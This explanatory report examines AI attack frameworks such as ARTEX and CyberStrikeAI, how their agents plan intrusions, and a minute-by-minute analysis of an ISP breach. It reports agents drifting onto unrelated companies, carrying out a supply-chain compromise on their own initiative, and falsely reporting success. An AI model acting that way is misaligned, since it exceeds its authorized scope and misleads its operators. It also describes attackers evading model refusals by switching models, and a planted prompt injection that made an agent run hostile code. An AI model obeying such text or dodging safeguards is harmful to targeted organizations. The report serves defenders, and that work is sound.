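# ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and Decipher's December 2026 report on intrusions run with AI attack frameworks

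## What Decipher reported and the terms it uses

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Much of the work is repetitive, and several developers have released software that uses a large language model to do it. The model works as an agent, which means that it has tools and a goal, and repeatedly acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. The software works with or without the owner's permission, so criminals can use it too. An AI attack framework is software of this kind, in which agents plan and carry out stages of an intrusion. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) prefers the term "agentic offensive framework". In an alert of 30 November 2026, which ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) summarizes, the agency named five: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI.

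Two days after that alert, the security news site Decipher published a short article by Dennis Fisher about ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026). Fisher writes that agentic frameworks are bringing a "fundamental shift" in the pace and adaptability of attacks. The article says that tools made for authorized testing have become key assets in many malicious campaigns, and that they shorten the time between the first compromise of a network and the theft of its data. It adds that a human may guide such an operation while the individual technical steps run at machine speed.

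These claims are based on two documents. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), an analysis that Microsoft had published the day before, on 1 December, examines an attack on an unnamed internet service provider. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, covers ARTEX and the criminals and spies who have adopted it.

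### The course of an ordinary intrusion

Most of the article's terms refer to parts of an intrusion, and those parts existed long before language models. In an imaginary example, a company has a customer website and, behind it, a database of names and addresses that an attacker wants to sell.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out which of the company's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and which look neglected. They look for either a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers never intended, or a working credential, such as a password or a digital key. The FBI sorts the ARTEX activity it knows of by stage and lists many examples of both. Attackers exploited flaws in web applications, and they also used weak administrator passwords, leaked credentials for remote access, and passwords that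 developers had left in the code of public web pages. Exploitation is the use of a vulnerability, and "post-exploitation", the main subject of Decipher's article, is whatever the attacker does once inside.

Suppose the company's website lets customers upload a photograph but doesn't check the file type. The attacker instead uploads a web shell, a small script that lets them run commands on the web server remotely. A web shell written in PHP, a programming language many websites use, is called a PHP shell, the kind found at the internet provider. The shell gives the attacker a foothold. A careful attacker soon adds another way back in, in case an administrator finds and deletes the first. This is called persistence.

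An attacker directs a compromised machine through a channel called command and control, or C2. The victim's machine usually makes the connection to a server that the attacker runs, because company firewalls tend to be stricter about incoming traffic than outgoing traffic. The attacker uses the channel to send commands and payloads (code to run on the victim's machine). If the company also blocks a server's outgoing traffic, the attacker can look for another compromised machine on the network that can still connect out, and use it as an internal relay to pass on traffic for the others. AI attack frameworks add a console, which is a web page hosted on the operator's own server, from which the operator directs the framework.

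The web server rarely holds everything the attacker wants, so the attacker commonly goes on to privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's rights) and a second round of reconnaissance, this time from inside. The FBI reports that attackers using ARTEX listed more than 110,000 entries in Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which an organization keeps records of its user accounts and computers, and identified which Windows machines lacked a particular security product. The next step is lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, often with credentials found along the way. The FBI also reports that security software on the machines blocked several attempts to reach domain controllers, the servers that check logins for a whole Windows network.

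The imaginary company's website needs the database password to work, so the password is stored in a configuration file on the web server. The attacker reads the file, logs in to the database and queries the customer records. The attacker can now see the data, but exfiltration, which means copying data out of the victim's network, has not yet happened. It may follow seconds or days later, and a defender who intervenes before then still prevents the theft.

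Textbooks present these stages as a sequence called a kill chain. The FBI's list follows MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques grouped by purpose. Real intrusions skip stages and return to earlier ones, and several stages can happen at once. That overlap was one of the things Decipher noticed in the provider case.

Investigators usually arrive after an intrusion and work from logs and leftover files. They can time the intrusion only from the first recovered command, which is the earliest attacker command they found, and the attacker may have been active for some time before it. They often publish indicators of compromise, which are specific traces, such as a file's digital fingerprint or a network address, that other defenders can search for in their own systems. Researchers also set up honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to attract and record attacks.

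### What each claim rests on

Decipher quotes Microsoft and the FBI, but the four claims themselves are in Fisher's words. In the quoted passages that bear on those claims, Microsoft's analysts describe what they saw in one network, and the FBI describes which models ARTEX users favor. This is normal in journalism, but the strength of each claim depends on how far Fisher's wording goes beyond the source document.

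The "fundamental shift" is the broadest of these, a claim about how attackers in general now behave. As evidence, Decipher cites Microsoft's analysis of recent intrusions, which it describes as concerned with the Linux infrastructure of internet providers (Linux is the open-source operating system that much of the world's server software runs on). Geller (2026) reports in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* that Microsoft described the provider case together with seven other attacks that probably involved AI, on governments, retailers, railroads and other infrastructure operators. The seven extra cases add less support than their number suggests. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), Microsoft could not tie them to a single console, operator or campaign, and has not confirmed that any of them used CyberStrikeAI.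 They shared a way of labeling tasks, a style of writing commands, and a quick rhythm of trying, failing and fixing.

Official opinion tends to support Fisher on pace. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, CISA thinks the frameworks increase the speed of attacks, the number of victims and the number of routes an attacker tries, while the techniques and vulnerabilities stay the same. Microsoft's team likewise called the techniques in the provider case "largely familiar", according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). So "pace and adaptability" is a fair choice of words. There is less support for Decipher's claim that the frameworks are also redefining the "complexity" of what happens after entry.

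The first half of the claim about testing tools is easy to confirm. The FBI notes that ARTEX's developer said the tool was for authorized testing within agreed limits, and CyberStrikeAI also began as a penetration testing platform. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reported that CyberStrikeAI's owner, the security company ThreatBook, discontinued it in late November after attackers had abused it.

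It is harder to say whether the tools are now "key assets in many malicious campaigns", and the evidence differs between them. There is strong evidence that ARTEX is widely used. The FBI reports that a variety of malicious actors have used it since at least August 2026 against organizations around the world, in industries from banking and defense to healthcare and law. Microsoft had already named six groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, in a post of 25 November, *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026). Decipher describes one intrusion that used CyberStrikeAI. It is very unlikely to have been the only one, given that CISA named the tool and ThreatBook decided to withdraw it, but neither organization gives a number.

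"Key" is also a stronger word than "used". Microsoft wrote that the six groups employed ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows", which suggests that it was a convenience for people who already knew how to break into networks. The FBI also describes attackers with little technical skill who can now attempt complex operations, and the framework may well be indispensable to them. The FBI cites more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles visible from the internet in early November, and The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a later figure of 8,427. These counts don't show how much attackers depend on the framework, because a console is only an installation, and its owner may be a criminal, a legitimate tester or someone merely curious.

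Decipher, citing the FBI, reports that ARTEX contains no language model and has to connect to an external one. The instances that attackers controlled most often used Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests). Decipher also writes that the developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub "soon after" the abuse began. By the FBI's dates, the abuse began in August or earlier and the code was removed on 8 October, so ARTEX was openly available to attackers for more than a month. By then others had made forks, independent copies of a software project that anyone can change and publish.

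Decipher's claim about data theft is the one its source supports least. Decipher writes that the provider case shows how the frameworks "compress the window between initial compromise and data exfiltration". The attacker was querying subscriber records only about seven minutes after the first recovered command. But that command may not mark the initial compromise, and Decipher itself quotes Microsoft's warning that the timings cover "observed activity only". The seven minutes also end at a query, which does not by itself establish exfiltration. ThreatRoundup's summary of the same analysis describes queries at the provider and exfiltration in connection with the seven other intrusions.

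The FBI's material does not supply the missing evidence. ARTEX users have certainly stolen data, and the FBI reports that they took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. But its speed figure, under three hours in some intrusions, covers the time from initial targeting to privileged access, which is again a different interval. Showing that the window has been "compressed" would also require knowing how long it was in comparable attacks without a framework. An attacker who can read the records in seven minutes can probably copy them out soon after, so the provider case makes Fisher's claim likely, but Fisher presents it as demonstrated.

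Decipher's introduction to the case has a small error in the order of events. It describes the attacker going from initial access to lateral movement and then to data, but the timings later in the article show that the attacker reached the subscriber records at seven minutes and had PHP shells on three neighboring servers by 13 minutes. A defender who waited for signs of lateral movement would have been too late to keep the attacker from the records.

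The last claim, about humans and machine speed, is the most carefully worded. Decipher says the operation "may be guided by a human" and attributes machine speed only to the individual steps. Its example is a probe of the provider's database servers. When an attempt failed, the attacker's side changed the layout of the data it sent, raised the waiting time from six seconds to eight, and tried again. Decipher attributes this to "the agent", and says elsewhere that the operation "autonomously" set up an internal relay when direct connections out of the network failed.

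"Autonomously" is Fisher's word. In the passage Decipher quotes, Microsoft's analysts say only that the operation established relay paths after the direct attempts had failed. They connected the attack to CyberStrikeAI because the compromised machines were communicating with an address that served one of its consoles. The Hacker News quotes them as writing that this ties the operation to the tool but "doesn't show how each action was performed", nor how the operator and the AI divided the work. According to ThreatRoundup, they concluded that AI assistance sped up the cycle of failure and retry, but that the evidence does not establish full autonomy. A person using a script could also have added two seconds to a timeout. When Decipher describes CyberStrikeAI as able to repair its own tools and retry "without operator intervention", it is describing what the software can do.

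The FBI makes a stronger statement about ARTEX. It too uses the phrase "machine speed", and it describes a framework "requiring minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". This supports the claim better than anything in the provider case, but the description covers how the framework operates in general and doesn't establish how closely any particular attacker was watching.

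## How ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI turn a goal into an intrusion

An operator of either framework starts by typing a goal into the console in ordinary language. A language model on its own can only write text, so the rest of the software turns that text into actions on a network and returns the results to the model.

### The agent loop

Suppose a town library suspects that its online catalogue runs on outdated software. Its technician installs one of these frameworks on the library's own network and types in the goal: find out which version the catalogue server runs and whether a newer one exists.

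The planner, an agent instructed to divide up work, splits this into tasks: find the server, get its version number, and look up the latest release. A worker agent takes the first task and finds the server's address. To get the version number, it writes a request to run a tool, a small program that contacts the server and waits five seconds for a reply. The framework runs the program, but the server doesn't reply, so the framework sends the model a line of text reporting a timeout.

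A conventional script would stop here, or repeat the same request as many times as its author had specified. The model receives the error and the history of the task, and can use them to write a suitable next step. The request may have failed because the server is off or slow, or because a firewall is blocking it. To find out, the agent loads the catalogue's home page, which arrives after eight seconds. It then repeats the original request with a limit of 20 seconds and gets the version number. The reply also refers to another server, which holds the loan records, so the planner adds a task to check it.

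*Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* (2026), by the security firm TrustedSec, describes the same cycle in attacks. In its account, the model reasons and proposes actions, while the framework supplies the tools, runs them, sets permissions and tracks what has happened so far. The deployment supplies the access. In the library, for example, the agent could reach the server only because the technician had put the agent on the right network. A change in any of these can change the outcome, so a framework's name is a poor guide to how capable a particular run will be. An operator can connect almost any model to ARTEX, but a weak one will still make poor decisions. This qualifies the fear among security experts, reported by Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, that ARTEX can turn any language model into a powerful hacking tool.

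Very little of the network traffic is new, according to TrustedSec. The agents run the same scanners that attackers and testers have used for years, but the follow-up has changed. A scanner might only list a stray file, while an agent can open the file, find a password in it, and test whether the password still works and what it unlocks. People could always do this, but few had time to do it for every odd result.

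A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so during a long job the framework has to resend whatever still matters, and the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine published systems for penetration testing and related tasks. Six kept their history only in the running text that the model reads. Of the other three, one wrote external notes and another stored its findings in a knowledge graph, which maps facts and the links between them. Some systems planned with a list of steps, and others with a tree of tasks that gained branches as results came in.

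Some evidence suggests that a separate planner helps. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) tested agents on 30 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges covered 14 classes of vulnerability and were chosen because no solutions were public. Agents working alone often took steps that were plausible at the time but followed no overall plan. Systems of several agents, especially those with a planner, reached solutions more methodically.

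### CyberStrikeAI

According to Decipher, CyberStrikeAI's agents break a high-level objective into a sequence of tool runs, as the library's planner did. The work is "not linear", so several agents can pursue different tasks at once. In the library, one agent could examine the loan server while another waited for the catalogue to respond. The agents change their methods in response to the results but keep the same objective.

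When a tool fails, an agent can read the output, change a setting such as a waiting time or the encoding of the data, and try again. Decipher calls this "self-healing", which overstates what happened in the library and the similar retries that Microsoft's analysts saw at the internet provider. Adjusting and retrying is still useful to an attacker, because many attempts to exploit a known flaw fail over small mismatches between the attacker's code and the victim's software, and finding the mismatch is tedious.

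CyberStrikeAI also manages web shells and command and control (C2). An agent that breaks in through a website can then keep using that access and move on to the machines behind the site, all from the same console.

Decipher contrasts this with traditional C2 systems, which it describes as relying on "pre-scripted payloads". In these systems, an attacker prepares code in advance and sends it to a compromised machine, which runs it as written. If the code fails because the machine has an unexpected configuration, somebody has to read the error, rewrite the code and send it again. Decipher slightly overstates the difference, because operators of older systems could also type new commands by hand, and good ones adapted constantly. But a person had to do the adapting and could attend to only a few machines at a time, whereas CyberStrikeAI gives much of that work to a model.

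### ARTEX

ARTEX does the same basic job with somewhat different components. According to the FBI, it is a multi-agent platform, written in the programming language Go, that translates goals stated in natural language into machine commands. The FBI's alert calls the agents that carry out these commands "super intelligence (SI) agents", but they are language models with tools, like those in the other frameworks.

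According to *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an overview by Talos, the networking company Cisco's threat research group, the operator supplies a target and an objective, a planner breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The framework records the machines it has found, their weaknesses and the progress of each task in a shared graph, so agents can build on one another's work. If one agent finds a password and another later finds a login page, the planner can create a task to try the password there.

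ARTEX differs most from CyberStrikeAI in what happens after entry. According to Cisco Talos, ARTEX does not come with a traditional command-and-control (C2) framework. Operators usually need separate software to control victims' machines. ARTEX supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, so operators can add what is missing. This would explain why Cisco Talos found ARTEX installed next to remote-control programs such as VShell and AdaptixC2, and next to GoPhish, which sends phishing emails. TrustedSec calls ARTEX an "offensive command-and-control platform", but seems to mean the operator's control over the agents.

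Other frameworks are packaged differently. According to the Cisco Talos overview, PentAGI has a web interface that displays the whole attack as a graph, and more than 700 copies were reachable from the internet. HexStrike AI has no comparable agent of its own and instead makes its tools available to programs that people already use, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Hephaestus runs from the command line, and its operator can direct it entirely through the messaging app Telegram. These frameworks use free scanners as well as paid services that solve CAPTCHAs, sell leaked passwords or disguise the origin of traffic.

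In an overview, Cisco Talos reports seeing frameworks carry out "full automation of the attack chain", but it expects lateral movement, the search for valuable data and its exfiltration to become autonomous in future versions. "Full" therefore seems to cover only the earlier part of an intrusion. The FBI, however, describes attackers using ARTEX to automate phases "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration". Both accounts can be true if attackers automate some of the later steps and perform others themselves.

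The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had misconfigured them, leaving their full databases open to anyone. These databases, which held the operators' instructions and the agents' messages, are the best evidence of how much the operators do. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) concludes that attackers can set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. Gibson's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that operators mostly checked on progress, asked whether a target had been compromised, or occasionally changed the priorities. In one campaign against cryptocurrency services, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages across 292 objectives without further prompting.

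This is stronger evidence of autonomy than a general description of the software because it records what particular attackers typed, but their behavior may not be typical. These ten people left their own databases open to the internet, so they were perhaps less attentive than most. A spy with one valuable target also has more reason to supervise each step than a thief trying hundreds.

### The models behind the agents

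The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the outside models that an operator can connect to ARTEX. It classes the last four as "open-source or Chinese-origin" models, although Grok comes from the American company xAI.

The FBI attributes attackers' preference for DeepSeek Flash models to the models' capability, price and lack of observable guardrails on work framed as penetration testing. Check Point's ten databases show the same preference. Gibson reports that only three of the ten installations had American models configured. The FBI's alert draws partly on other organizations' research, so the two findings may not be independent.

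All three reasons make sense given how the loop works. Each step sends the model a long history and gets back a short instruction, and a campaign contains many steps. If each of the 400,791 messages in the cryptocurrency campaign had cost one cent, the total would have been about $4,000, compared with about $400 at a tenth of a cent each. A cheap model that needs a few more attempts can easily cost less overall, provided it is good enough to make progress.

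Guardrails are a harder problem because an honest tester and a criminal may send a model exactly the same request. Only the tester has permission from the target's owner, and the model has no way to check that. Developers must therefore either block legitimate testers too or accept some misuse. In the databases that Check Point examined, guardrails took effect only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. According to Gibson, the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. Opus 5.5 did not do the job, but the operator could get around its refusal with little more than a change of settings.

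*CyberPersistBench* (2026) gives some idea of how often safety policies stop this kind of work. It tests whether agents can install software on a compromised machine and keep their access to it, with three attempts at each of its 203 tasks. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, safety policies blocked all three attempts on 22 tasks, or about 11%, and in Claude Code on six, about 3%. They may also have blocked one or two attempts on other tasks, but most tasks remained open to an agent that kept trying.

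A company that hosts a model can also act against the account using it. The trade news site SecurityBrief reported in September 2026 that Google had disabled accounts and other assets connected to several campaigns. Google also said it had used what it learned to improve its models' safety systems. In one case, an intruder got into a victim's cloud environment, switched on the AI services there, and requested more graphics hardware to run AI workloads at the victim's expense.

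Stolen AI credentials make account bans less effective. Amazon's investigators found groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models on a large scale. According to Greig's account of their findings, the groups used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. When a provider cancels a stolen key, the customer it belonged to is inconvenienced and the thief switches to another. Attackers can also avoid providers altogether by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

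ARTEX's dependence on an outside model is therefore a weakness, but a limited one. A ban or refusal can interrupt a campaign, and may end it for an attacker with no money or stolen keys, but it is much less likely to stop a group that has configured several models and can switch between them from the console.

### Noise and wrong turns

The frameworks are also noisy. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as high in volume and "forensically noisy", meaning that it leaves many traces and may set off alerts. In an example from Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which TrustedSec summarizes, ARTEX generated hundreds of logged events while trying to gain the ability to run commands on one web server. An operator can tell the agents to work more slowly and try fewer things, but then loses some of the framework's main advantages. Noise also matters less if the attack is over before anyone reads the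 alert, which is the FBI's main worry.

Each step in the loop depends on the model's reading of the last result, so one mistaken reading can misdirect all the later steps. If the library's slow server had returned a maintenance page with its own version number, the agent might have recorded that number and reported success. TrustedSec notes that repeated testing improves accuracy only when the model uses the responses to correct its hypothesis. An agent that keeps testing the same mistaken assumption just produces more traffic, and it can spend a lot of money investigating a false alarm.

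The same software could carry out a sophisticated intrusion and still misjudge whether it had stolen any money. In the cryptocurrency campaign, agents produced 230 findings, including some serious weaknesses, but the attacker earned nothing. Gibson reports that agents sometimes took a successful reply from a server as proof that they had stolen the money, when the server had only confirmed that it had processed a request. Elsewhere in the ten databases, agents exploited exposed databases and cloud credentials, and in one case found and carried out a supply chain compromise (an attack on a supplier to reach its customers) on their own initiative.

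A Danish security firm tested how easily a target could mislead ARTEX. Joensen (2026), in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, connected it to the model GLM-5.3 and set it to attack the firm's own domain. The agents soon began to consider other companies that resembled the target but were unrelated to it. This fault, called scope drift, is serious for an authorized tester because attacking the wrong company is a crime, though a criminal has less reason to care. Joensen then left misleading information for the agents to find, and ARTEX began to attack the machine it was running on.

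Joensen also planted text on the firm's website to trick the agents into running hostile code. The model recognized the first version as a probable trap and refused. A revised version exploited the agent's habit of retrying after a failure. It answered the agent's attempts with a series of invented errors until the agent ran the code, which gave Joensen control of the attacking machine. The agents' tools were also not isolated from the console, so anyone who took over an agent could read the operator's secrets or shut the whole system down. This was one test, with one model, by someone who knew the attack was coming, but it shows that a target can manipulate agents that read whatever it publishes.

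### How well the agents perform in tests

Yu and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests of penetration-testing agents. They tested three systems: PentestGPT, which advises a human; PentestAgent, which works autonomously; and EnIGMA, which was made for capture-the-flag challenges. Each system ran with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, on 20 tasks. In each task, the system was given a target machine with a publicly known vulnerability, the vulnerability's identifier and a concrete objective, such as reading a particular file. It had no access to the target's source code. Each system and model pair made three attempts per task, and the researchers checked all 360 runs by hand.

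The systems reported success in 132 runs, but only 69 of these successes (19% of all runs) were valid. In the other 63, the system had misjudged the result, relied on evidence that did not support it, or obtained the answer by guessing or another invalid method. The best combination of system and model solved half of the tasks within three attempts. Most failures occurred while the system was confirming that it had found the vulnerable part of the target or trying to trigger the vulnerability. The newer model helped some systems more than others.

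Nearly half of the reported successes were false, and the cryptocurrency thief's agents made the same kind of mistake. Yu and colleagues recommend that a separate component, not the agent that did the work, judge success from the evidence. The raw success rates are less informative about the attacks of late 2026, because the study tested neither ARTEX nor CyberStrikeAI and both of its models date from 2025. The task was also easier than most real ones in one respect, because someone had already told the system which vulnerability to use.

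That kind of help makes a large difference. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recounts early work in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities when given their published descriptions, and 7% without them. A much larger test from August 2026 found a similar gap with a newer model. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes 1,148 simulated networks, built by placing each of 287 attack routes in four versions of a network. In each one, the agent has to go through several machines in turn to reach its objective. Agents had one attempt per network, with limits of one hour and 300 turns.

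The model Kimi-K3 reached the final objective in 15.4% of runs with the least information, 20.1% with a little more, and 55.7% with the most. No level included instructions or ready-made code for exploiting the flaws. For every model, success also fell by about ten percentage points between the simplest and the most crowded versions of the same route. In a crowded network, the agent has more machines to examine and more chances to follow a useless lead.

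Many agents have struggled to move from one machine to another. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) found success rates below 10% on the most realistic benchmarks, which combine the search for targets, several linked vulnerabilities and active defenses. It concludes that agents that are good at individual steps can't necessarily complete an attack. This is partly because an attack can fail at any step. An agent that succeeds at each of six steps 80% of the time will complete all six in about a quarter of its attempts, if failures are independent and it can't recover from them. Being able to go back and retry a failed step can raise that rate.

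The survey also averaged the best reported results for each year. The average fell from 30% in 2023 to 25% in 2024 and below 15% in 2025 and 2026. Harder tests explain the decline better than worse agents do. The 2023 figure comes from a single benchmark, and researchers have since moved from isolated puzzles to whole networks.

Recent models do better on such networks than the survey's figure suggests. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working through Codex, averaged 31.71% without hints and 46.34% with concrete ones, counting a success in any of three attempts. In one run, against a defended environment of three separate networks, the model found an administrator's credentials in a database, tunneled into the second network and then reached the third. It couldn't find the credentials for the last server, so it never completed the route. The researchers judged that complete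 compromise and stealth were still difficult for agents, but an intruder who got that far into a real company would already have done a lot of damage.

GLM-5.2, from one of the model families that users can connect to ARTEX, succeeded at 64 of the 203 persistence tasks in *CyberPersistBench*, or 31.5%, again with three attempts at each. Success rates like these can be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company they break into, though they would be poor for a professional hired to test one company. An agent that succeeds against 15% of its targets would break into 150 out of 1,000, and the attacker could ignore the rest. The true success rate may be much lower, because researchers make sure that benchmark targets have a way in, and real targets may not have one. Failed attempts are also cheap. RapidPen, an earlier system that *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable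 Target?* also describes, broke into 60% of its practice machines for between 30 and 60 cents a run.

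## The intrusion at an internet provider, minute by minute

The attack that Decipher uses as its main example appears to have begun on a Linux server that ran one of the provider's own web applications, written in PHP. The attacker had found a way to make that application run commands on the server. ThreatRoundup reports that Maniath and Jasmin named no catalogued vulnerability as the way in, which is unsurprising because the public catalogue mostly covers widely used products and this application was custom software.

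### From the first command to the subscriber records

The first commands that investigators recovered were routine. The attacker used them to identify the machine, the account running the commands, the kernel version, the limits PHP's settings placed on scripts, and the application's most relevant files. The attacker then went directly to the parts of the application that handled database access, according to a Microsoft passage quoted by The Hacker News. Intruders often survey the whole machine first.

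The choice made sense because an application that displays customer records has to log in to the database that holds them. ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker read the application's security settings, database connection details and the routines it used to decode stored credentials. Developers often scramble stored passwords, but the application has to unscramble them before each use, so an intruder who can read its code can usually unscramble them too.

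*Linux, Oracle и искусственный интеллект. Рецепт массового взлома интернет-провайдера* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the case, adds that the records were in an Oracle database on another machine. The attacker queried it using helper code already in the application, so they didn't need to bring any software. The queries therefore came from a machine that regularly connected to the database, which probably made them harder to notice.

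Some database logins failed, and the attacker responded by changing the account, the routing settings or the service name, which identifies the database on an Oracle server. Some of these failures may have come later in the intrusion. About seven minutes after the first recovered command, the attacker was querying subscriber records, which held names, addresses, telephone numbers, account identifiers, the locations of connections, and network identifiers for customers' equipment.

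The attacker first looked at how the tables were laid out, then counted records and read samples, and then joined details about the same subscribers from several tables. Antipov mentions that some commands checked which fields had been filled in. An analyst learning an unfamiliar database and a thief deciding what to copy would both do much the same.

Antipov writes that customers' data was stolen, and notes that Microsoft does not say how many customers were involved. The other accounts describe only queries at the provider. The attacker had to see some results to choose the next query, so at least a few sample records probably reached the attacker. This does not show that anyone copied the customer list.

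### Three more servers and a way out

Meanwhile, the attacker used the application settings on the first server to find web applications on neighboring servers. The attacker sent test requests to these applications and found an upload handler, the part of a website that receives files from users, which accepted a PHP shell. The attacker then used the same route on more than one server, and by the 13-minute mark three neighboring servers had shells on them.

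This reuse explains some of the speed. Only the first of the three servers required investigation, and the others took little more than repeating the upload. The total may be higher than three, because the Microsoft passage that Decipher quotes refers to "several peer servers" over the whole intrusion.

The attacker also installed native executables, compiled programs that run directly on the operating system. Unlike a PHP shell, which normally acts only when it receives a request, a native program can keep running and open its own connections. According to Antipov, some machines could connect directly to the attacker's infrastructure but others could not. The attacker found a server that could connect out and that the other machines could reach, and made it an internal relay. Programs elsewhere in the network then connected to an address inside the provider, and the relay passed their traffic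 on.

The accounts differ on the order of these steps. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says AI Hacking Tool Breached an ISP in 13 Minutes*, puts the executables after the relay. Microsoft's summary, as Decipher quotes it, mentions the shells, then the executables, then the relay. The second order is more plausible because a relay has little use until there are programs that need it, but the two steps may well have overlapped.

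Microsoft's analysts say the attacker collected data, spread to other servers and built the relay at the same time. Antipov points out that the attacker was therefore gaining new access before finishing the collection of subscriber data. An administrator who noticed the strange queries and shut off the database account would have stopped one part of the operation but left the shells in place.

Parallel work would be expected from a framework that hands tasks to several agents, as CyberStrikeAI does, but it doesn't prove that one was used. Two or three people working at the same time could produce the same overlap, and so could one experienced attacker who starts a slow query in one window and works in another while it runs.

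### What the clock leaves out

The published times do not all start from the same moment, and some steps have no place on the clock at all.

| Time | What happened | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Preparation and the original break-in | Before the recovered record begins |
| Zero | First recovered command on the web server | |
| About 7 minutes | Queries of subscriber records | First recovered command |
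| Within 13 minutes | PHP shells on three neighboring servers | First recovered command |
| "Within minutes" | Internal relay | Failure of direct outbound connections |
| Within a few hours | Containment | First recovered contact with the console |

Press accounts have tended to misstate when the count starts. Faisal writes that the attackers went from first access to customer data in about seven minutes, and ThreatRoundup's advice to readers also counts from the "first foothold". Antipov opens by counting from the first captured server, though the article later gives the correct starting point. The attacker could already run commands on the provider's server at minute zero. Faisal's title says the provider was "breached in 13 minutes", but that is how long the breach took to spread.

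Nobody outside the investigation can say how much time is missing, but it could be a lot. A flaw in a widely used product often comes with published instructions for exploiting it, but with a custom application, somebody probably had to probe the site to learn how it behaved and find a mistake in it. That might have taken a person several days, or an AI agent an hour. The attacker might also have bought access from another criminal who had already done the work.

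The direct route to the database code could be a sign of an earlier visit, since an intruder who already knew the application would have had no reason to survey the whole machine. But an agent told to find customer data might also have gone directly to the code most likely to lead to it.

In the passage that Decipher quotes, "a few hours" is the time "from the first recovered console contact to containment", which presumably starts at the earliest known connection between the provider's machines and the attacker's console. That contact and the first recovered command may have been seconds apart or much longer, so subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong. Even so, the attacker could query the subscriber records long before the intrusion was contained. Those hours may matter more to the customers than the first seven minutes, since they gave the attacker plenty of time to copy data.

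### What the retries show

Microsoft's case for AI involvement depends heavily on how the attacker responded to failure. The Hacker News lists six areas in which the analysts saw the attacker repeatedly make changes after getting a result: database access, data collection, internal discovery, tool development, the spread to other servers, and the routing of communications.

In Decipher's most exact example, the attacker was probing Oracle listeners, which are programs that receive connection requests on behalf of a database. When an attempt failed, the attacker changed a packet offset from 26 to 28 bytes and the timeout from six seconds to eight. An offset is a position in a message, counted from its start. A program that reads or writes a value two bytes away from where it belongs will misread the message or send one the server can't use.

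The longer timeout shows very little, since a person or a simple script could have made the same change. The change of offset is more informative because it suggests that somebody or something had examined the failure. Many message formats contain two-byte fields, so a programmer who overlooked one would make an error of that size and could then notice it in the output. But a human programmer would have made the same correction, and a script could have tried several offsets if its author had foreseen the problem.

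The two numbers also don't measure how long the attacker took between attempts. If a corrected program came four seconds after the error, it would be hard to explain without a model, because a person could barely have read the error in that time. Ten minutes would be an ordinary amount of time for a person to correct the program.

Journalists disagree about who made the changes. Decipher credits "the agent", while Antipov, describing what appears to be the same evidence, credits the attack's operators. In the passages quoted in the press, Microsoft's analysts mostly attribute actions to "the operation" or "the activity", which is compatible with either version. Antipov also links the changes to the relay, while Decipher and The Hacker News link them to a database probe. The database is more likely, because The Hacker News was following Microsoft's own list.

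Some less publicized items on that list are better evidence. During internal discovery, the attacker repaired a parser, a piece of code that picks out useful items from text. The repaired version handled differences in capital letters and spacing, and accepted several addresses where the first version had apparently expected one. A script that only tries a list of settings could not have done this, because the repair required recognizing what the parser had missed and rewriting the code.

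The attacker also wrote a custom client for network management and tested it against a simulated reply on the same machine. Such clients normally communicate with routers and similar equipment, so the attacker may have been interested in more than customer records. Testing against a simulated reply first is good engineering practice. Few people would bother with it during an intrusion, but coding models do it routinely, and it takes almost no extra work.

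The repairs make it hard to believe that one person did everything by hand. A skilled attacker could easily make any one of them, but making them all in a few hours, on several servers, while also exploring a database, would take an exceptionally quick person or a team. The repairs are equally consistent with agents working through the failures on their own and with a person reading each result, asking a model for corrected code and running it.

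Faisal reports that Microsoft found the seven further intrusions through task identifiers and command patterns similar to those at the provider, which implies that commands at the provider also carried such identifiers. People seldom number the commands they type, but software that hands out tasks has to keep track of them, so at least some of the commands probably came from an agent system.

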